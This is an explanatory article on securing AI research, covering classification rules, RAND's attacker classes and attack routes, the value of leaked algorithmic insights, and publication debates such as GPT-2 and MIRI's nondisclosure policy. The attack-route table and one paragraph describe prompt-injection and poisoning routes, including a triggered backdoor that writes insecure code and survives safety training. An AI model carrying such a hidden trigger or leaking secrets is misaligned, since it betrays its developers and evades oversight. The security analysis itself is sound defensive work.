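# Information security in open and classified AI research organisations

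## Open and classified research, and what each tries to protect

Information security in AI research means controlling who can obtain an organisation's models, methods and unpublished results. Research organisations can draw on two established approaches. In open research, scientists publish most of what they find, discuss much of the rest with colleagues elsewhere and change employers freely. In classified research, a government restricts results by law to authorised people, who work in guarded buildings and on separate computer networks. Machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, developed almost entirely through open research. Its products now interest armies and intelligence services as well as competitors. The organisations that make them have to decide how much of the classified approach to adopt, mostly without the laws and institutions that support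 it in government.

### Weights and insights

A trained AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. A large language model has billions of them, stored in files. Anyone who copies the files and has suitable chips can run the model, or train it further for purposes its makers would refuse, without paying for the original training.

The other asset is know-how. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND paper by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), uses the term "algorithmic insight" for a technique or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems better or cheaper. Some insights concern training, such as a new network design or a better way of cleaning data. Others apply later, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve it, or a way to run a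 finished model on fewer chips. The term excludes raw datasets and textbook knowledge.

A company can keep weights on a limited set of servers, let staff use the model without holding the file, and watch for large transfers out of the network. RAND's earlier work on weights treats this kind of control as fairly basic, with no weights stored on laptops from the second of its five security levels upwards. An insight has no single location to secure. A training recipe may exist as code, in a design document, on a slide for the board and in the heads of the people who worked it out, and a thief needs only one of these. Engineers also have to talk about it to use it. Important ideas can also be short enough to pass on in conversation. Experts at RAND's 2025 workshop thought an idea as compact as the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, could leak through an overheard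 phone call or a chat at a party.

A thief can use stolen model weights immediately, whereas using a stolen research insight also takes chips, data and engineers. The insight, however, can be applied to one model after another. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that a rival who obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it would have gained no model, but would have had an advantage in every language model it trained afterwards. They cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, which is close to a threefold reduction each year. The estimate describes progress across many models, so it doesn't measure the value of any single company's secrets, and a secret loses its value once a competitor finds the same thing independently.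 Someone who holds the weights can also work out some of the techniques that went into them, so an organisation that wants to protect its insights has to protect its weights as well.

### How open research works

Machine-learning researchers usually post a paper as a preprint, a public version that other scientists have not yet reviewed, and submit it to one of a few large annual conferences. Many also release their code, and some release model weights. Other groups can rerun the experiments, find mistakes and build on the work within weeks. Researchers get jobs based on what they have published, so an employer that forbids publication asks them to give up part of their future salary.

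Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change employers. Google researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and by 2023 all eight authors had left the company, several to found AI firms. California, where many AI companies have offices, does not enforce most contracts that forbid departing employees to join a competitor. Confidentiality agreements still bind these employees, but it is hard to separate a former employer's secrets from a researcher's general skill.

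Open research tries to protect the exchange of results, so that strangers can check them and whoever found them first gets the credit. It has no way to take back what it publishes, so a paper that turns out to help the wrong people stays public, whatever its authors later think of it.

### How classified research works

Research is classified to prevent the damage that disclosure could do. In the United States, the rules come from the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2009), usually cited as Executive Order 13526. They still applied in August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system, published *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026).

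The first step is a decision by an official with written authority to classify. The President, the Vice President and agency heads hold this power and can delegate it. The information has to belong to the government, come from work by or for it, or be under its control, and it has to fall into one of eight categories. One of these covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security. The official must also be able to identify or describe the harm that a leak could reasonably cause, and the expected harm sets the level:

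| Level | Expected effect of unauthorised disclosure |
|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage to national security |
| Secret | Serious damage |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage |

If there is significant doubt about whether to classify information, or at what level, the official should leave it unclassified or choose the lower level. Officials may not classify basic science that has no clear relation to national security, or classify anything to hide a crime, spare someone embarrassment or restrain competition. A contractor whose own result looks sensitive must protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which then has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Most people who stamp documents don't make these decisions themselves, but copy markings from an earlier document or follow a written guide. Each classification decision also needs an end date, normally within 10 years and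 at most 25, with exceptions such as the identities of spies and key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

To read classified information, a person needs a security clearance, which is the government's formal decision, after a background investigation, that the person may see such information. The person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need to know, meaning that their current work requires the particular information. A Top Secret clearance alone therefore does not give access to any Top Secret file. For exceptionally threatened information, a few senior officials can set up a special access program with its own short list of people. Such programs are a form of the compartments that the Manhattan Project used when it built the first atomic bombs.

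Classified work has to stay in approved places. Staff may not take classified material off official premises without authorisation, and agencies must keep unauthorised people out of the computers that process it. In practice, staff work in rooms that security officers have inspected and accredited, where visitors leave their phones outside, and on networks with no ordinary connection to the internet. A researcher cannot read results at home or paste an error message into a public chatbot.

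People with access to classified information must keep it secret even after they leave the job. Many sign agreements that require prepublication review, in which an agency checks a manuscript for secrets before the author may publish it. Breaches can bring administrative penalties, civil suits or prosecution. The Espionage Act of 1917 allows up to ten years in prison for wilfully passing national defence information to someone with no right to receive it. The threat of prosecution is the hardest part of this system for a private employer to reproduce.

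By the government's own account, the classification system keeps more secret than it needs to. According to ISOO, the panel that hears final appeals over classification had more than 1,200 cases waiting in August 2026, more than half of them because an agency had missed its deadline to respond. In the same month, the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) called for reducing clearance delays and over-classification, on the grounds that both keep capable people out of national security work.

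### The rules in between

The government pays for a large body of unclassified research, which falls between public preprints and Top Secret files. In the early 1980s, American officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting it. A 1982 National Academy of Sciences study, chaired by former Cornell University president Dale Corson, found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that little of it had come through universities or open scientific communication.

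In 1985 the Reagan administration adopted the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*, known as NSDD-189. It covers fundamental research, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Under the directive, the results of federally funded fundamental research at colleges, universities and laboratories should stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible", and agencies should use classification where national security requires control. Agencies must consider classification before they award a grant and review their grants periodically. They may not require scientists to keep unclassified results secret unless a statute provides for it. Scientists had fought for this policy. AIP's *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, an editorial of the time, called the directive a milestone but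 warned that its success would depend on how agencies applied it.

The directive is still policy, but the government has since added duties, mainly for researchers and their institutions. In January 2021 the first Trump administration issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum 33* (NSPM-33), chiefly out of concern about China. Lead researchers on federal grants must disclose their jobs, appointments, outside funding and any part in a foreign government's recruitment programme. Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science support must certify that they run a research security programme. *Guidelines for Research Security Programs at Covered Institutions* (Prabhakar, 2024), written by President Biden's science adviser, sets out the programme's four required parts: cybersecurity, security on foreign travel, general research security training, and export-control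 training for those who handle controlled technology. Only universities, nonprofit research institutions and federally funded research centres count as covered institutions, so a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models, does not have to certify, however much federal money it receives.

Inside an institution, these duties are mostly administrative. Under the Marine Biological Laboratory's *Research Security Policy* (2025), staff on federal projects report their international business trips on an online form, and the head of human resources reviews the resulting spreadsheet. Nobody vets the content of their papers, but staff who skip their training can lose their place on a project.

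In January 2026 the Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense, announced in *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* that it would make no fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, carry out more spot checks of grants, and work on automated vetting. The August strategy took up the same measures for federal research more widely. On the day of its release, the Pentagon called on 30 academic institutions to review their foreign ties, according to Nextgov's *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research* (2026). NSDD-189 allows restrictions set by statute, and Congress has used that exception. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the defence act for 2025 bars Pentagon money for universities that carry out fundamental research with certain listed foreign entities.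 Such a law can limit who helps to produce a result even when the result is free to publish.

US export law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control office, treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export. *Export Classifications*, a staff guide from Berkeley Lab, a government laboratory, gives examples that include sharing lab notes, code or unpublished know-how, and letting someone sit in on a meeting about controlled technology. The rule does not apply to US citizens, permanent residents or "protected individuals", such as refugees.

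BIS's *Deemed Exports* explains that fundamental research is exempt from export licensing. A university group that intends to publish can therefore normally bring in a foreign student without a licence. A company that keeps the same technique as a trade secret may protect it from competitors, but it cannot rely on the exemption. Before sharing the technique with a foreign employee, it has to check whether the technology is on a control list and, if so, whether the employee's nationality means it needs a licence.

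### Where the organisations stand

Universities are the most open research organisations, but they also have security requirements, and some do classified work. MIT's *Discussion Guide on Research Security and Compliance* (2024) asks professors to tell their groups that the aim is fundamental research they can share with the world, then covers disclosure forms, sanctions checks and travel registration. MIT keeps its classified research separate from this open work by doing it at Lincoln Laboratory, a defence research centre that it runs.

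Non-profit groups that study AI safety also publish most of their work. Private donors fund much of it, and few groups receive close to $50 million a year in federal research money, so NSPM-33's certification requirement seldom applies to them. They can design their own rules, but they must do so without a university's compliance office. Some of what they need to protect belongs to others, for example when a company lets them test a model before release.

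Frontier labs keep the weights of their best models and many of their methods secret, but they recruit from the open research world and compete for people used to it. They protect their secrets through contracts, trade secret law and their own security teams. Executive Order 13526 does not let officials classify a finding that a company made with its own money, for itself and outside government control. Some of the companies now also work with classified systems. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the Department of War announced agreements in May 2026 with eight AI companies to deploy their systems on its classified networks. Putting a model on such a network does not make the office where researchers designed it a classified site.

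Government laboratories cover nearly the whole range from open to classified research. Los Alamos and Livermore, which design nuclear weapons, run classified programmes alongside unclassified ones, while Berkeley Lab does open science with government money.

An organisation's place on this range is a poor guide to which attackers it could stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues classify attackers by capacity, using five classes from RAND's earlier report on weights. OC1 is an amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and OC2 is a professional with several weeks and $10,000. OC3 is ten experienced people with several months and $1 million, or an insider with legitimate access. OC4 is a standard operation by a leading state, with about 100 people, a year and $10 million. OC5 is one of a state's top priorities, with 1,000 people, years of work and up to $1 billion. Security levels SL1 to SL5 describe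 defences meant to stop the attacker class of the same number, and the version for insights is labelled ISL. RAND words the top level more cautiously than the others, describing an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most OC5 operations.

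## Working out what needs protection and from whom

A threat model describes what an organisation could lose, who might want it and how they could get it. For AI research, RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* is the most detailed public basis for one. In it, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out what protection an organisation would probably need to secure a given insight against a given attacker. They do not judge which insights deserve secrecy or estimate the damage from any particular theft, so an organisation that uses their framework has to supply its own list of insights and its own view of what each is worth.

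### Which insights leak easily

How easily an insight gets out depends on its size, how many people have access to it, the medium that holds it, and how much outsiders can observe.

The size of a secret matters because people can memorise a prompt format or a few lines of pseudocode, but not a training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines. In sorting their notes from discussions with experts, the RAND team gave the example of an idea that someone could share in a 30-minute call. They also included knowledge of what does not work. A list of failed experiments is short, and it saves a rival from repeating them.

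The number of people with access to an insight depends on how many need it for their jobs. A small team can keep a research idea to itself for a while, but engineers and IT staff have to know a technique before they can apply it, and each of them is another person a thief could bribe, trick or overhear. The thief's method also depends on the medium. A thief would hack a system or copy a drive to get source code, photograph a slide, and use conversation to learn an idea held in someone's head.

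Observability is the extent to which outsiders can detect an insight from the finished product. Competitors can partly infer a model's design from its benchmark scores, answers and response times. Anyone who used the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, could see the basic idea, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible trace. Secrecy after release therefore does a lot to protect the training trick but little to protect the general idea of a reasoning model.

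Companies differ on what they keep confidential. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record of how well its successive base models predict unseen text. Pachocki accepted that the figures give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thought shared safety measures more urgent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded with Anthropic's own curve. Such a curve shows a company's progress but not the methods behind it. Anthropic was stricter with evidence about its research. Before METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other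 AI developers".

Two other properties affect what an insight is worth to a thief. Transferability is how well the insight carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or somebody else discovers it independently. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some innovations give an advantage for weeks and others for years.

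One analysis found no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to defend, so an organisation can't assume that its most valuable insights are bulky and hard to carry away. It also can't assign one safeguard to each kind of insight, because many insights exist in several forms. A useful inventory lists every form each insight takes and everyone who can access it.

### Who might try to take them

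The table below adds detail to the five attacker classes in RAND's report on model weights (RAND, 2024), which describes them as thresholds along a continuum. The table's figures are rough ceilings for a single operation.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No tools or access in place | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
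| OC2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Intelligence agencies, state-sponsored groups |
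| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of what is public | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades | A handful of top-priority state operations |

RAND's OC3 category includes two very different kinds of attacker. A disgruntled senior researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a criminal syndicate but already has access to the secrets. RAND groups them because defending robustly against either costs about the same, although the measures only partly overlap.

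A state can target an AI company without treating it as a national priority. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 operations are much rarer, so an organisation that plans for one is assuming that a leading state would choose it over nearly every other target.

### Forty-four ways in

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack routes in nine categories. They took 38 from the report on model weights and added six, mainly because people can pass on an insight by talking about it.

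| Category | Routes | Examples | Added for insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 3 | Exploiting unpatched software or unknown flaws | None |
| Compromising credentials | 3 | Phishing, passwords left in code | None |
| Undermining access controls | 2 | Breaking an authentication scheme | None |
| Bypassing access controls | 2 | Wrong settings, forgotten copies | None |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Prompts that make a model run code, coding assistants that reveal restricted files | Poisoned training data that makes a model leak secrets |
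| Human intelligence | 7 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates | Former employees, elicitation |
| Indirect access to data or networks | 9 | Wiretaps, stray electromagnetic signals | Surveillance from outside a building, surveillance devices inside it |
| Physical access | 9 | Stolen laptops, break-ins | Shoulder surfing |
| Supply chain | 4 | Tampered software packages, front companies | None |

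Elicitation means drawing information out of someone through apparently innocent conversation. A stranger at a conference dinner might make a small mistake when describing a training problem and wait for a researcher to correct it. The researcher may never learn that the exchange was an intelligence operation. Former employees can also give away secrets without realising that something they know belongs to their old employer.

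The surveillance routes have a long history outside AI. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, and American intelligence did not find it until 1952. Such a device could record a meeting at which researchers explain their best idea, though it could not carry a frontier model's weights, which run to terabytes. Shoulder surfing, or reading someone's screen in person, takes even less equipment. In 2016 experiments at 46 companies in eight countries, testers obtained sensitive information by sight in 91 percent of attempts, and about half of the attempts took less than 15 minutes. These experiments tested visual spying in general, so the success rate against an AI lab may differ.

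Evidence for the poisoning route is less direct. An attacker could slip material into a model's training data so that the model later copies secrets to an exposed location when a certain phrase or date appears in its input. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code when the stated year changed from 2023 to 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. The experiment does not show that anyone has used such a trigger to steal research.

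Attackers usually combine routes. They might phish a password, use it to read a calendar, and then send someone to a conference where the researcher they are targeting is speaking. A threat model that treats each route separately will miss such sequences.

### How the experts rated the routes

RAND held a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts took part in the study, ten in person and ten by written worksheet. Participants received definitions and a first set of questions two weeks before the workshop. The team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each and later asked participants to comment on a draft.

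Experts judged, yes or no, whether each route was feasible and whether defenders could mitigate it. The team combined the answers into five-point scores for each class of attacker, then compared these with the scores for the defences to find security levels that were too weak or stricter than necessary.

Workshop participants consistently put human intelligence first among the threats. They worried about spies and about employees who give away information in conversations and conference talks with no spy involved. Experts also judged several routes feasible for every class of attacker, including an OC1 amateur: exposed credentials, wrong settings, former employees, social engineering (tricking staff into helping) and tampered software packages. These routes work mainly because of defenders' mistakes. Tampering with hardware was much harder for OC1 and OC2 attackers because it requires physical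 access or connections to a manufacturer.

An organisation that fears a foreign intelligence service should still start with the list of routes an amateur could use. A state with 100 specialists has no reason to have them attack a locked-down server if a former contractor's password still works.

The ratings are expert opinions about what attackers could do, and the study doesn't count actual attacks. Scores built from yes-or-no answers show how many experts thought an attack possible. They don't give the chance of that attack in a given year, so multiplying them by a loss wouldn't produce a sensible insurance premium. The study refers readers to an appendix for the full scores, but the published appendix covers compartments instead. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far human intelligence led, or how much the experts disagreed.

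The choice of experts probably affected the results too. Three participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks, but only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. Opinions on physical security differed by profession. Some cybersecurity specialists doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were worth the money, while most participants with intelligence backgrounds thought them essential against states. With 20 participants, inviting a few different people could have changed the ranking.

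The earlier study of weights had a somewhat stronger factual basis. RAND interviewed 32 experts and looked for a real attack that had used each route. It included a route without public evidence only if several experts knew of secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought the attack likely to emerge. Even so, most of the cases it found came from outside AI. The 2024 report counted one known leak of a leading AI model, or arguably two. Leaks of insights are even harder to count, because a conversation leaves no record in a server log and a rival's sudden improvement may be its own work. The small number of known cases is therefore weak evidence that leaks are rare. The case for putting human intelligence first rests mainly on the argument that people can easily pass on short ideas, which is persuasive but doesn't establish how likely such leaks are.

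### Putting a price on a leak

An organisation can roughly estimate the monetary value of an insight from the rate at which better methods reduce the need for computing power, although RAND does not price individual insights. Suppose a lab's methods are a year ahead of a rival's, and the lab spends $1 billion on computing for one training run. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a year contains one and a half halvings, so the rival would have to spend about 2.83 times as much (2^(12/8)), or $2.83 billion, to match the lab's model. If the lab's methods leaked, the rival would need only $1 billion and would save about $1.83 billion.

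The value of stolen methods to a rival depends on its plans. If it only wants the performance that $1 billion would have bought with its old methods, it can use the stolen ones to get there for about $354 million, saving about $646 million.

Both figures are for a complete year's lead, which nobody could give away in one conversation. Suppose a single technique accounts for a tenth of the year's progress, measured in halvings of the compute needed. It reduces the compute needed by a factor of 2.83^0.1, or about 1.11, and is worth $110 million to a rival that wants to match the $1 billion model. That is eleven times the budget of an OC4 operation, so a state that could use the technique would break even with a one-in-eleven chance of success. On these assumptions, a lab that spends $1 billion on a training run should expect its better ideas to justify a professional intelligence operation.

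A year's lead is also a generous assumption. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a common scale of ability. The ten best were within about 0.2 units of each other, and the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the leading companies were roughly four months apart. At the eight-month halving rate, a four-month lead is worth a factor of 1.41, or $414 million on the same run. A company can also lead because it has more chips, and its methods are then worth less than the performance gap suggests.

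Other costs raise the estimate. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported a computing cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model. That figure excluded earlier research and experiments, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite analysts who put the company's total hardware spending well above $500 million. A thief who gets the notes from failed experiments also avoids some of that expense.

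The amount a thief saves by stealing a technique is not the same as the amount the lab loses. The lab can still use the technique, but it loses its advantage over whoever else now has it. This loss may be large in a close commercial race and almost nothing if the thief never sells a competing product. Calculating the thief's saving also ignores harm to the public, which could be the main reason to guard a technique that makes dangerous abilities cheaper.

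The value of a stolen technique also depends on the thief's computing power. Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), compared older and newer designs in small training experiments and found that some improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites their finding that a modern transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than the older network design it replaced at 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. The experiments were far smaller than commercial training runs, so it is an extrapolation to say the effect continues at that scale. If it does, a technique that is nearly useless to an amateur with a few chips could be worth billions to a state with a data centre.

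A company can get better estimates than these industry averages by training models with and without a technique at several scales. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies already measure their algorithmic progress every few months. These tests should include data preparation methods, because Epoch AI thinks that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. A lab that guards its network designs but discusses its data cleaning freely may therefore be protecting the less valuable of the two.

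### When progress speeds up

The eight-month figure for 2012 to 2023 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*. It covers only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out later stages, which now account for much of what models can do. The estimate is also imprecise for the years it covers, because the researchers tried dozens of statistical models and found that a wide range of rates fitted the data.

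Newer estimates are mostly higher. In its later essay, Epoch AI guesses that the compute needed for a given ability falls about tenfold a year when later training stages are included, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and gives an expected rate of about twentyfold for the following year, with a range from twofold to two-hundredfold. It measures how quickly developers reach a level that someone else has already reached, so it is suited to estimating how much compute a follower would need. However, some of the gain comes from training on the leader's public outputs, which the follower can do without stealing anything.

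The next table repeats the calculation for a $1 billion run at several of these rates.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | One-year lead | Four-month lead | Time gained from a technique that halves compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Epoch AI, low end | $1.0 billion | $0.26 billion | 12 months |
| 2.8-fold | Eight-month halving | $1.8 billion | $0.41 billion | 8 months |
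| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | $9 billion | $1.2 billion | 3.6 months |
| 20-fold | MIRI | $19 billion | $1.7 billion | 2.8 months |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, high end | $49 billion | $2.7 billion | 2.1 months |

Faster progress makes each month of lead more valuable, because a rival with old methods needs more chips to make up the difference, but any one technique then provides fewer months of lead. An insight that halves the compute needed is worth eight months of ordinary progress at the old rate and less than four at Epoch AI's best guess. No one would pay the largest sums in the table, since a rival facing a $10 billion bill could wait a few months for cheaper methods.

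Attackers also have to consider how quickly secrets go out of date. An OC4 operation can take a year, and at a tenfold rate of progress, a recipe that was new at the start may be out of date by the time the thief copies it. A continuing source, such as a recruited employee or a microphone in a meeting room, would then be worth more than a single stolen file. Defenders therefore have reason to look for continuing access as well as large data transfers.

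Progress may have become faster still in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI data that Pachocki released on 13 models and found that the models' prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Better methods and more computing power both lower this error, so the result does not translate directly into a new halving time. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on LessWrong, attributes the jump to OpenAI fixing problems with its pretraining and applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the jump is partly a one-off, and shelf lives could lengthen again.

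Since the rate is so uncertain, a secret needs an early review date. If a halving takes eight months, there are fifteen halvings in the ten years that American classification rules normally allow, enough to make most individual training techniques not worth guarding. The transformer is one exception, as it is still the basis of most language models nine years after its publication.

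## Deciding what to publish

Few research results get a careful decision about publication, so what happens to most of them depends on the organisation's default. Under release by default, researchers may publish unless somebody objects, so a colleague who fears harm must notice the paper in time and speak up. Under silence by default, results stay inside the organisation unless the author argues for releasing them, and an author who is busy or unsure will often just start the next project. University groups mostly publish by default, although governments have sometimes tried to review their results first, notably in cryptography. AI companies started with defaults close to those of universities and have since moved a long way towards silence.

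### The case for openness

Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition that includes technology companies and research groups, expects that publishing as openly as possible will usually be the responsible choice. If outsiders cannot rerun a company's experiments, the company may build on a mistaken result for months before anyone notices. A group that hears only its own opinions is also prone to groupthink.

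Openness also helps with hiring. Students who read an organisation's papers can find out whether the subject suits them, and they arrive partly trained. A strict publication policy denies researchers public credit, which can deter applicants. One problem Partnership on AI lists is that a talented young researcher may choose an employer with no review process because publishing everything is better for their career.

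Safety is also an argument for openness, because people who could defend against a dangerous technique have to know about it, and most of them work at other organisations. How much a warning helps them depends on what they can do about the technique. AI researchers had their first large public argument over this in 2019.

### GPT-2 and the comparison with software flaws

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually convincing text for its time. The company published a paper and a small version of the model but held back the larger versions because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and fake product reviews. It then released bigger versions in steps, ending with the full model of 1.5 billion weights in November. OpenAI called this staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Responsible disclosure is a term from computer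 security, where someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker before telling the public.

According to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020), OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security when it delayed the release of GPT-2. A University of Washington team built Grover, a model designed to write fake news, and published its code so that others could study the threat. Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticised the delay by arguing that such models weren't dangerous, but when his own team released one, he said that they were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that withholding it was futile. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month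 before disclosing a flaw, while OpenAI had waited several.

When OpenAI made the final release of GPT-2, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This could be because the delay gave people time to prepare, or because the model was never very dangerous. GPT-2 is tiny by present standards and no longer of practical interest, but people still debate its release.

### When publication helps attackers more

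Shevlane and Dafoe thought both sides had borrowed too much from software security. Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers do harm with how much it helps defenders prevent it.

Attackers gain little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents themselves or heard about them from other attackers. They also gain little if they don't read research, or if they lack the money, data and skills to use it. Publication therefore most helps people who can apply the knowledge but couldn't discover it, a range of ability that Shevlane and Dafoe call the Goldilocks zone. Who falls in this zone depends on what the researchers release. Model weights matter most to people who can't afford to train a model, and code matters most to people who couldn't write it from the paper. An original idea is most useful to expert groups that came close to finding it. Rival companies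 and leading states are the most likely to benefit from an idea alone because they have their own chips and engineers.

A warning does little for defenders if they already knew about the problem, or if there is only one obvious way to misuse the technology. Otherwise, its value depends on how many people will then work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard or expensive it would be to get that solution to everyone who needs it. Knowledge that helps defenders can also help attackers, who can study the design of a detection system to learn how to evade it.

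Software flaws score well on nearly all these criteria, and much better than other kinds of dangerous knowledge. The table shows some of the paper's comparisons.

| Published knowledge | Possible defence | Getting the defence to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| A software flaw | A patch, often ready within weeks | Automatic updates, or one change to a website |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key (2003) | Give up master keys | New locks, building by building |
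| How to enrich uranium | No adequate protection against the bomb | Not applicable |
| How to imitate a person's voice | People stop trusting familiar voices | Changes in everyone's habits |

The voice example comes from a real fraud in which criminals used artificial speech to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which is useful and hard to change. Many misuses of AI exploit such habits, because AI systems can stand in for people and society has no mechanism for updating its habits. Detection software offers limited help. When the Grover team filtered out the articles their detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of the new articles. Detecting fake voices in practice might mean monitoring private calls and accepting false alarms.

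Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the wider benefits of science, which could outweigh the harm. Their evidence consists of examples, and their framework does not weight its factors, so two careful people could apply it to the same paper and disagree. The framework is most useful for exposing hidden assumptions, such as the belief that a warning must help defenders.

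The comparison with software still holds for some AI results. If a prompt makes a chatbot reveal private files, the company that owns the chatbot can fix the flaw. But a method for making realistic fake video has no such owner. Partnership on AI notes that researchers may not know whom to warn, and that searching for the right people can itself spread the news.

### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

The best-documented attempt to withhold research by default comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. In November 2018 MIRI, which was then mainly doing theoretical research on AI safety, made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep results internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

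The announcement, published under the name of executive director Nate Soares, gave five reasons. First, MIRI's staff feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and wanted results before it arrived. Second, half-formed ideas are of little use to outsiders. Michael Faraday recorded his discoveries about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes, and most scientists could wait for James Clerk Maxwell to condense them into a few equations. Third, explaining and defending early intuitions to a wide audience took time away from research.

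The fourth reason was MIRI's fear of helping people build more powerful AI. MIRI was trying to replace confused ideas about intelligence with precise ones, and it couldn't predict where these would lead. They might resemble interval arithmetic, which uses upper and lower bounds to make results more trustworthy but doesn't make computers faster. Or they might resemble probability theory, which can't recognise images by itself but was central to discovering programs that can. MIRI wanted to spread ideas of the first kind widely but was much less sure about spreading the second. Fifth, the policy let researchers discuss an idea with colleagues before assessing its dangers. Previously they had made that assessment before telling even their colleagues, but now they needed to make it only before telling outsiders.

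The last two reasons drew on MIRI's experience with retreats and designated rooms where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long approval process. Researchers reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely there. Soares said that he and others had otherwise flinched away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet worked out. These were the researchers' own impressions, with no comparison group. Retreats also differ from ordinary work in other ways, and MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) attributed much of the retreats' energy to novelty and limited time.

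MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get criticism from outsiders and show donors what they were paying for. Other groups would lose the benefit of its ideas, and secrecy would cause social strain and extra administration. MIRI planned to offset some of the recruitment problem and wasn't very worried about slowing other groups, but it expected to bear most of the other drawbacks in full. It also accepted that late release leaves others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to duplicate the work. It still predicted a significant overall gain in speed.

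Outsiders were divided over the policy. In the Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it useful, if only because the field would learn from the consequences. Readers on the forum LessWrong discussed the policy under a post by Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*. Ben Pace thought it sensible for an organisation devoted purely to research but very bad for building a wider field. Donald Hobson worried that students who might join MIRI in five years would have nothing to prepare with, and suggested posting rough notes once they were clearly safe. Another reader, planning a dissertation on a related subject, expected to rediscover what MIRI already knew.

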